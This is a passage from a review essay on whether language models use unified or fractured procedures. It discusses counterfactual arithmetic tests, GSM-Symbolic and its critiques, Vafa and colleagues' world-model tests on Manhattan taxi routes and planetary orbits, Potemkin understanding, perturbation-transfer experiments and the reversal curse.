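In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran paired tests on a larger scale, with 11 tasks and four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2). Each task had a default version, using the rules most text assumes, and a counterfactual version with one rule changed. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base ten but 62 in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine. In other tasks, the counterfactual version swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, or numbered the items in a Python list from one instead of zero.

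Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models had understood the new rule. In base nine, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one, so the answer for 18 should be 20. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misreading the rule probably doesn't explain most of its failures. The models still did consistently worse on the counterfactual versions, although usually better than chance.

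All four models added two-digit numbers better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare but closer to ten. This is the best evidence that the models relied on familiar cases, because neither the size of a base nor its distance from ten explains the difference.

Even so, this does not show that the models had a separate adding procedure for each base. A model could convert the numbers to base ten, add them with its only adding procedure and convert the result back. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the model will be right 90% of the time in base ten and 73% of the time in base nine. Practice at converting common bases would explain why models do better in those bases. Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility for a task that asks for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A model might recall the melody in its usual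 key and then transpose it, as musicians often do. They think that relying on transposition may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key. But a melody stored once and transposed when needed is not fractured, even if the transposition often fails.

An unfamiliar request can also make the whole answer worse. When GPT-3.5 was asked to write programs that draw objects, 99% of its programs had valid syntax for upright objects, but only 62% did for upside-down ones. The rules of syntax don't depend on an object's orientation, so a separate procedure for upside-down objects seems an unlikely explanation for the drop.

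### When a more probable answer wins

Some content effects come from the answer rather than the question. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested models on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding requires the same operation whatever the message is. They made some messages less predictable by changing a single word, as in "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on", where a reader expects "thinking". They counted how often the models gave the correct word and how often they gave the expected one. With rarer shifts, the models' answers differed more from the correct message, and the badly wrong ones were often well-known sayings.

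A single decoding procedure could produce this effect. Suppose it leaves one letter uncertain, and the coded text alone favours "thanking" over "thinking" by four to one. If the rest of the sentence makes "thinking" twenty times as likely as "thanking", the combined odds favour "thinking" by five to one. The model will then decode predictable messages better than surprising ones, although it uses the same procedure for both.

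Probability does not explain every error, however. GPT-4 once decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much less probable word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the model poorly separating the instructions, which were about decryption, from the message.

### Changing names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They gave 25 models the original questions and the 5,000 variants, with eight solved examples in each prompt. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

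| Model | Original questions (%) | Variants (%) | Variants with irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants without the extra clause than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Changing only the names, which leaves the arithmetic the same, had less effect than changing the numbers. This weakens the case for fracture, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder.

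In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on ICLR Blogposts, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov criticised Mirzadeh and colleagues for comparing each model's 50 variant scores with its original score as if the original score were exact. The original score comes from only 100 questions, and a model with a true accuracy of 88% could easily score anywhere from 82% to 94% on that many. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Testing one model from each family together gave weak evidence of a general decline. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but do not think extensive testing adds much to their main point.

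Ivanova and colleagues also found that the variants might be harder. One original question involves 62 toys, while its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. Using a separate addition test, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the question's calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, which had no drop, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points. These results are suggestive, but they come from one template.

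Długosz and her co-authors checked the whole set and confirmed that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger. They then ran the test again on 20 of the open models and fitted the results of each with a statistical model of the form

log odds(correct) = uₜ + βV + δG.

Here uₜ is the baseline for template t, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original question. G is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the question's numbers, a measure of how large they are. A negative β means the language model does worse on variants.

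Without G, eight of the 20 models had a significant drop, compared with about one expected by chance. With G included, only four of those eight still had a significant drop. The other models may still have had a small drop, because 100 original questions are too few to detect one reliably.

Długosz and colleagues then tried four other prompt formats on the eight affected models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests it had trouble with calculation. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the solved examples listed the known quantities and the goal under separate headings, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not fully explain it. The researchers found no other explanation for these two models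 except patterns learned in training.

Even if a model has learned patterns, its procedures may not be fractured. Gemma 2 9B solved 79.1% of the variants and 87% of the original questions. It would get the same scores if it used one general procedure for both and had also memorised the answers to 38% of the originals. The memorised answers would raise its score on the originals without making the general procedure any worse. A general procedure plus memorised answers could also explain why, in Wu and colleagues' addition task, GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base ten than in other bases as the numbers grew from two digits to four.

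### Adding an irrelevant clause

Adding irrelevant clauses to problems caused the largest drops in accuracy in the GSM-Symbolic study, and Ivanova and colleagues found these drops significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

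In March 2026, the forum post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. With those, accuracy fell by at most two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The post argues that it was reasonable for the models to treat the added details as relevant, since people rarely mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters.

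This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop in these three models. With 117 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way for a model that gets 95% right, so the test could miss a small effect but not a drop of 30 points. The selection of clauses is a bigger concern. If the same clauses tend to cause errors in different language models, keeping only those that GPT-5.5 labelled irrelevant may also have removed the ones most likely to cause errors in other models. A second sorting by Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but human judges would be a better check.

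### Controls for the rival explanations

A paired test can rule out most of the alternatives to fracture, but each one needs its own control.

| Rival explanation | Source of the gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | One kind of content splits into more tokens | Match the token counts, or compare models that split text differently |
| Difficulty | One version needs larger sums or extra steps | Match the steps, and let a program do the arithmetic |
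| Prompt wording | The model misreads one version or depends on a familiar format | Use several wordings and a comprehension check |
| Competing habits | A more probable answer or a rule of grammar conflicts with the instruction | Vary the answer's probability, or build the same conflict into both versions |
| Competence against performance | The model has the procedure but does not always carry it out | Allow written steps and give worked examples |

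Tokenisation may have contributed to the GSM-Symbolic results. Llama 3 8B represents any number of up to three digits as one token, whereas Phi-3.5-mini uses one token per digit. Changing 62 toys to 162 therefore adds a token only for Phi-3.5-mini. This could explain why performance dropped for Phi-3.5-mini but not for Llama 3 8B, although the two models differ in many other ways.

The last row of the table uses the linguistic distinction between competence, which is what a speaker's knowledge makes possible, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A model's score can depend heavily on whether it can write out its steps. According to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 decoded no words for most shifts of a cipher when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it wrote out its steps. An experimenter who allowed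 only direct answers might have concluded that GPT-4 had no procedure for most shifts.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, written steps made PaLM-2 worse at addition in bases 10 and 16. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the other bases, but the gap remained large for bases 9, 11 and 16. A gap that remains despite such help is better evidence of fracture than one found with a single prompt.

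### Content effects in people

People also reason better about some content than other content. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. People accepted 71% of the invalid conclusions that were believable, but only 10% of those that were not. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, which judged arguments more accurately when the premises were true. The models were also more accurate when a valid argument had a true conclusion or an invalid argument had a false one.

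Arithmetic can depend on the setting too. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) describes a study of five children who sold goods at markets in Brazil. The researchers posed as customers and asked for prices and totals, and the children got 98% right. Later, the same children got 74% of similar word problems right, and 37% of sums given without a context. One child correctly priced four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each, reaching 140 by building up from the price of three. On paper, the same child multiplied 35 by 4 with the school method and wrote 200.

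Belief can mislead people who are able to reason logically, so a content effect does not prove that a general procedure is missing. But the coconut seller did use two procedures for the same multiplication, one worse than the other, so content effects can also be signs of something like fracture in people. If so, fracture is not unique to networks trained by SGD, and finding some of it in a language model would not show that the model is less well organised than a person.

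Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people, given enough time, can apply what they know to unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test people on their 11 tasks. A fair comparison would give people and models the same prompts and similar opportunities to work through them.

### When a later model stops failing

Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4 adds up the objects correctly every time, both for chickens, ducks and geese and for every other category. They consider two explanations. Training on many more examples may have unified the separate procedures, perhaps through grokking, the delayed generalisation seen in the division network. Or GPT-4 may still have separate procedures that now cover more cases, much as the SGD skull network covers every pixel. They leave the question open in one passage, but in another they say that GPT-4 seems to have unified its counting. Alternatively, GPT-3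 may only have misread the question about animals.

The second explanation makes fracture hard to test with outputs alone, because even right answers would not count as evidence against it. But Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to show most where training data are thin, and that can be tested. An experimenter could ask GPT-4 about 3 wugs, 2 daxes and 4 blickets, then repeat the question with many other invented nouns and numbers. If GPT-4 has only learned to add common objects, it should do worse on these questions. If it uses a single adding procedure, it should do as well as before, provided that it reads the invented words as things to count.

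Success on invented nouns would be evidence that the model uses a single procedure, but not proof, since it could have one procedure for familiar objects and another for everything else. Inspecting its arithmetic circuits would be a more direct test. An experimenter without access to them could train the model on a new counting rule using only pencils, then test whether it applies the rule to chickens.

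## Whether answers across a domain fit one underlying model

Paired prompts test two questions at a time, but in a domain with strict rules, such as street directions, a researcher can work out every valid answer in advance and check whether a model's answers across the whole domain fit a single set of rules. If they don't fit, no single consistent set of rules, applied without error, could have produced them all. A fit is less informative, because networks with the same outputs can differ internally, so it would not prove that the model stores the rules once.

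### Two tests on a street with four places

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat a domain as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which every move from a state is either invalid or leads to one next state. They call this machine the domain's world model. A language model has recovered the world model if, after any valid sequence of moves, the language model allows exactly the same continuations as the machine.

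The obvious check is whether the model's next move is legal, but a model can pass it almost every time without coming close to recovering the machine, even though identifying the legal next moves perfectly after every sequence would mean it had. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

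Their two tests use longer continuations. Suppose a street has four places in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Every walk starts at place 1, and each move goes one place left (L) or right (R) without leaving the street. The walks R and RRL both end at place 2, while RR ends at place 3. Both L and R are valid from places 2 and 3, so distinguishing these places takes a longer continuation such as RR, which is valid from place 2 but runs off the end of the street from place 3.

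The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two walks that end in the same place. The distinction test checks whether, when two walks end in different places, the model identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. The table shows the results of both tests on three simple programs, using two moves to the right as the continuation.

| Program | After R | After RRL | After RR | Compression (R and RRL) | Distinction (R and RR) |
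|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the place correctly | Allows | Allows | Rejects | Pass | Pass |
| Allows every move | Allows | Allows | Allows | Pass | Fail |
| Ignores moves to the left | Allows | Rejects | Rejects | Fail | Pass |

All three programs would pass the one-move check after these walks. The program that ignores moves to the left fails in a way that looks like fracture, because it treats one place as two depending on how the walk got there. The program that allows every move has the opposite fault and treats different places as the same.

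A pair of sequences scores 1 for compression if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if there is any disagreement. The distinction test has two scores. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not the second, and M the set that the model accepts after the first sequence but rejects after the second. Then

recall = |B ∩ M| / |B|,

where the bars count the members of a set. For R and RR, with continuations of at most two moves, B contains only RR. Recall is therefore 0 for the program that allows every move and 1 for the program that ignores moves to the left. Precision works the other way round, as the share of the model's own shortest distinguishing continuations that really do separate the two states.

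### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned taxi journeys into sequences of an origin, a destination and compass directions, and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next token. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes.

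All three models gave valid routes at least 96% of the time on new pairs of origin and destination. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Language models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as allowed by the model if its probability was above 1%. They also tested detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

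| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

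A single detour seems to have been enough to make the model trained on shortest routes fail on most of the journeys that had one. Its training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect about a third of journeys, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 points. However, this model had never seen a driver leave the shortest route, so the failures may come from unfamiliar input as much as from an inaccurate learned map. Its low recall is also hard to interpret. Shortest routes don't include legal turns that lead away from the destination, so a model can learn its training data correctly and still have lower recall because it gives those turns a low probability.

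The model trained on random routes is a fairer test of whether a transformer can learn the map. When detours replaced half of all turns, 97% of its routes were still valid, but it failed the compression test half the time. It scored 100% for compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only single next turns, so its inconsistencies appeared only in longer continuations.

Rare disagreements could produce the score of 0.50. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations and failed the pair if, after the second route, the model disallowed any turn in them. If each continuation had 25 turns, each pair would involve 750 turns, and independent disagreements on one turn in a thousand would make about half of the pairs fail.

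The pattern of the errors is harder to dismiss. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by 6,400 journeys from this model, using a method that kept to real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a journey required it. About a fifth of the journeys were invalid, because their origins and destinations differed from those used in training. On the resulting map, some streets leave an intersection in one direction but lead in another, and some could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct journeys at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those journeys was much closer to the real one.

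This control makes it unlikely that the model had the right map and only made occasional errors in writing out the turns. It does not rule out that the model had the right map but sometimes lost track of its position. The model would then give a series of turns that fit a different intersection, and the reconstructed map would need nonexistent streets to match them.

The 1% cut-off is another weakness, because a small change in probability can turn an allowed move into a disallowed one. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work by replacing the threshold with adversarial sequences, which are inputs chosen to expose a model's errors.

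### The same tests on large language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. Each clue rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. If two lists of clues leave the same arrangements possible, a model should accept the same further clues after either list.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats, but it scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The other seven models' compression scores ranged from 0.08 for Llama 2 70B to 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.

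One noisy procedure could produce scores like GPT-4's. The compression test tried five further clues for each pair of lists, and a pair failed if GPT-4's verdicts differed on any of them. Suppose GPT-4 had a single procedure for judging clues, which gave the right verdict with probability q and made independent errors. Two verdicts on the same clue agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(pass) = (q² + (1 − q)²)⁵.

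This equals 0.21 when q is about 0.84. In the distinction test, GPT-4 had to accept a clue after one list and reject it after the other, so the expected recall is q², which equals 0.56 when q is about 0.75. A single procedure that gets between 16% and 25% of its verdicts wrong would roughly account for both scores. GPT-4's answers may therefore come from one unreliable mechanism, even though they do not fit one consistent set of rules.

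### How a model fills in missing data

Another approach is to give a model a new task with too few examples to determine the answer, and see what it predicts for the remaining cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others that also fit the data. A foundation model is trained on a general task, such as predicting sequences, and then adapted to other tasks.

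On the street with four places, the probe would first assign each place a random label, 0 or 1. It would then fine-tune a copy of the model on a small number of walks, each with the label of the place where it ends, and record the labels the copy predicts for other walks. Each further round would use new random labels and a fresh copy. If the model extrapolates from the map, two walks to the same place should get the same label in every round, while two walks to different places should often get different labels.

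Vafa and colleagues measure these two properties as

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

where m(x) is the label predicted for the walk x, and φ(x) is the place where the walk ends. They rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A low R-IB means that the model splits one state into several, as in a failed compression test. A low D-IB means that it merges different states.

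On a street of five places, a transformer's preferred next move was always legal, but its R-IB was only 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step, scored higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer was worse at separating places with the same legal moves (0.63) than places with different legal moves (0.71). Training on next moves may encourage this, since places in the middle of the street differ only in which moves become possible several moves later.

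### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² above 0.9999).

They then ran the probe with 100 small datasets, each containing 100 examples. The target in each dataset was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newtonian mechanics. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that received these quantities directly. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

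A more concrete test asked for the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G·m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning the transformer on known forces, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law for all five samples.

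A model can predict orbits well without representing a planet's mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow almost the same path around a star. Failing to predict a force that depends on that mass would therefore be weak evidence about how well the model represents orbits. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses stay constant within a system, so the model only had to predict how the force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again failed to recover Newton's law.

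The results are good evidence that the transformer did not extrapolate using Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. Vafa and colleagues call the samples different galaxies, but they drew each one at random from the same test set and used the same fine-tuned model for all. If that model's predictions followed one complicated function that no short formula fits well, symbolic regression could easily return a different poor approximation for each sample. To show that the model had several laws, the researchers would need to find groups of solar systems in which the same wrong formula kept reappearing.

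In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor across the five solar systems tested, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law for any of the models. Because the masses are constant, anyone who recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated all the other values from a single known one. These models were trained on a great deal of text about gravity, so they may have learned the law but failed to recognise the problem, or made mistakes in hundreds of small calculations.

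### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes cases where a model states a rule correctly but fails to apply it. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked separately, it said that the two words do not rhyme.

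Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by understanding a concept. They treat a correct definition as a keystone. If a model defines a concept correctly but then misapplies it, they call the failure a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. Classification has two possible answers, so the paper doubles its error rate to make guessing score 1. The overall error rates, called potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classification after this doubling and 0.40 for each of the other tasks. The conference version gives 0.44 for classification, but the seven models'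 scores average 0.55 in both versions.

A separate test measured incoherence by having a model generate an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new conversation, judge whether its own output was an example. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate of disagreement too, but the table gives the error rates without doubling.

| Model | Classification errors (%) | Generation errors (%) | Editing errors (%) | Disagreement with own example (%) |
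|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 | 9.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 | 6.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 often applied concepts wrongly but rarely contradicted itself, which is what a single, consistent misconception would produce. Failing to apply a definition therefore does not by itself show fracture. Defining a concept and applying it also require different abilities. A model can learn the definition of a haiku from a single sentence, but writing a haiku requires counting syllables, which tokens do not mark. A model's disagreement with its own example is better evidence of fracture, because producing and judging an example should both depend on the same idea of the concept.

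A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises *Potemkin Understanding* for having no human baseline. It argues that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not establish understanding even in people. It also argues that doubling the error rates makes them harder to interpret. That complaint is fair for the classification and incoherence rates, but the post also halves the generation and editing rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled.

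The researchers anticipated part of the first objection. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that passing these made later success only modestly more likely. They also give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. Neither reply replaces a human baseline. The Brazilian coconut seller, who could multiply at the market but not on paper, shows that people can have similar gaps.

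A final, automated test started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade the answers. To catch models that approve everything, each model also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Double the rate of wrong grades averaged 0.62 across nine models. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also approve its own mistakes, but that holds only if every wrong grade reflects a misunderstanding rather than a careless slip or a badly written question.

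The two self-checking tests also rank the models differently. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had an incoherence score of 0.03, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o. On the automated test it did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.66 to GPT-4o's 0.46. The LessWrong post notes this mismatch but doesn't explain it. Until someone does, neither score is a safe measure of a model's general coherence.

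### What could produce inconsistent answers

Inconsistent answers show that no single consistent model reliably governs the outputs. But even the highest rates of inconsistency in these studies could come from one noisy mechanism. If GPT-4o had one representation of each concept and made independent errors in 20% of its examples and 20% of its judgements, it would disagree with its own examples 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, which is the observed rate. Repeating each question many times would help to test this, because random errors should vary between attempts. An error that always recurs for the same prompt needs another explanation, which could be a consistent misreading of the prompt.

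Several mechanisms should make answers consistent within groups but not between them. Suppose the taxi model had one map for routes that reach an intersection from the north and another for routes that reach it from the south. Two routes from the north would then pass the compression test, but a pair with one route from each side would often fail. Average scores cannot reveal such groups. Vafa and colleagues found that the compression score of the model trained on shortest routes fell as the number of two-way streets at an intersection rose. This does not point to separate maps, because intersections with more two-way streets may simply be harder.

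A model may also contain the right information but use it badly when producing an answer. This could explain GPT-4o's mistake with "out" and "soft", since it also judged that the two words do not rhyme. The taxi study offers some internal evidence too. A simple linear readout of the last hidden state identified the current intersection 99% of the time in the model trained on random routes, even though that model failed half of the compression tests. But the researchers trained the readout separately, and it may have picked up information that the model does not use to choose turns.

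## How far one learned change spreads

If a model uses the same representation in several contexts, a learned change to that representation should affect all of them. Experimenters can therefore look for fracture and entanglement by teaching a model something new in one context and checking where else its answers change.

### Training on one corrupted sentence

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, reduce this test to a single training example. They fine-tune a language model on a sentence with a deliberate mistake, such as "A glam quacks" instead of "A duck quacks", and measure how far the mistake spreads. If the model has one representation of ducks as animals, the probability of "glam" should also rise in other sentences about the animal, but rise much less in sentences about duck as food or about ducking under a beam.

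Call the original word o, its replacement a and the rest of the sentence c. Training reduces the loss

L = log p(o | c) − log p(a | c),

so each step makes "glam" more probable and "duck" less probable. One to five steps are usually enough. Rozner and Shain then measure the effect in a different sentence, c′, with the log odds-ratio

R = log [ (p̃(a | c′) / p(a | c′)) × (p(o | c′) / p̃(o | c′)) ],

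where p is the model's probability before training and p̃ its probability afterwards. R is zero if the odds between the two words have not changed, and positive if the mistake has spread.

For example, suppose that in "The ___ led her ducklings" the probability of "duck" falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while that of "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Then R = log(100 × 2), or about 5.3. If, in "We ate roast ___ with plum sauce", "duck" stays at 0.4 and "glam" rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, then R = log 2, or about 0.7. The odds of "glam" relative to "duck" have risen 200-fold in the sentence about the animal but only twofold in the one about food.

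A small rise in the probability of "glam" in every sentence means little, because training can cause it just by changing the vector stored for that token. The evidence is how much the rise differs between sentences. For a tiny step of SGD, R is proportional to the inner product of the two sentences' gradients, the same quantity that distinguished the two V networks.

### Suffixes, word senses and missing objects

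The suffix -er means different things in "taller" and "teacher". Rozner and Shain took 98 sentences containing such words, trained a model to drop the suffix in one sentence, and measured how much more likely it became to drop the suffix in each of the others. They repeated this for every sentence, starting each time from the original model. They summarised the results with a score called the AUC, which is roughly the chance that two sentences of the same kind show more transfer than two of different kinds. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect separation.

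A second test used 20 nouns with two to five senses each, such as "square" and "bank", and replaced the noun with "glam". Both tests used masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the words on either side. For comparison, Rozner and Shain scored the cosine similarity of the words' hidden states, using the layer that gave the best result.

| Model | Suffixes, trained | Suffixes, untrained | Suffixes, hidden states | Senses, trained | Senses, untrained | Senses, hidden states |
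|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.529 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.556 | 0.755 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.871 | 0.553 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.514 | 0.868 | 0.811 | 0.502 | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.893 | 0.845 | 0.515 | 0.889 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.537 | 0.908 | 0.692 | 0.563 | 0.713 |

The scores near 0.5 for untrained models matter most because they make it unlikely that a few steps of fine-tuning created the grouping. With random weights, RoBERTa-large showed transfer only between words that ended in the same token, regardless of the suffix's function. After ordinary training, a shared final token no longer caused transfer from "taller" to "teacher". The average R was 1.73 between words of the same kind and 0.003 between words of different kinds.

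When its layer was chosen using the correct answers, hidden-state similarity separated the suffixes better than perturbation in all five models, by margins that ranged from slight to large. At the last layer, it did worse than perturbation in all five. Similar hidden states show that information about the suffix is present, while transfer shows that this information affects how the model learns.

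Perturbation works much worse on words that span several tokens. With RoBERTa-large, it scored 0.981 on suffixes in single-token words but 0.796 in multi-token words, where hidden states scored 0.917. Rozner and Shain suspect that the original and corrupted sentences no longer line up when, for example, "merrier" has more tokens than "merry". An experimenter who found weak transfer between multi-token words could easily mistake this problem for fracture.

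A model that represented only parts of speech could also do well on the suffix test, because comparatives such as "taller" are adjectives and words such as "teacher" are nouns. In one variation, Rozner and Shain trained the model to put "blue" in the gap, which gave it no information about the missing word. The AUC was still 0.743, so the surrounding sentence accounts for a good part of the separation.

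Linguists disagree about how far the many constructions with a missing element share one representation. In "I know who the man liked", for example, "who" stands for the missing object of "liked", so adding "him" at the end would be a mistake. In their syntax test, Rozner and Shain trained the next-token model Pythia 1.4B to make a mistake in one such construction and tested it on others. This test has a tighter control, using near-identical sentences with nothing missing, such as "I know that the man liked him". R averaged 0.90 higher in the constructions with a missing element than in these controls.

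Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout its training, so Rozner and Shain could see when this sharing appeared. At step 512, a mistake spread equally to sentences with and without a gap. By step 2,000, it had begun to spread more to sentences with a gap, and the difference was much larger by the final step, 143,000.

The sharing was also incomplete. Transfer, with the control's effect subtracted, averaged 0.69 when only one of the two sentences had its gap inside an extra clause, as in "who the nurse said that the man liked". It averaged 1.12 when neither did and 1.36 when both did. Pythia therefore seems to treat the constructions as partly the same, which fits neither complete unification nor complete fracture.

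### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a case in which a learned change fails to spread. They invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

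| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order (%) | Correct when it reverses the order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A model can score zero even if training has made the correct name more probable, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities. After training on name-first sentences, GPT-3 gave the correct name no detectably higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Using other model sizes, a larger dataset or extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

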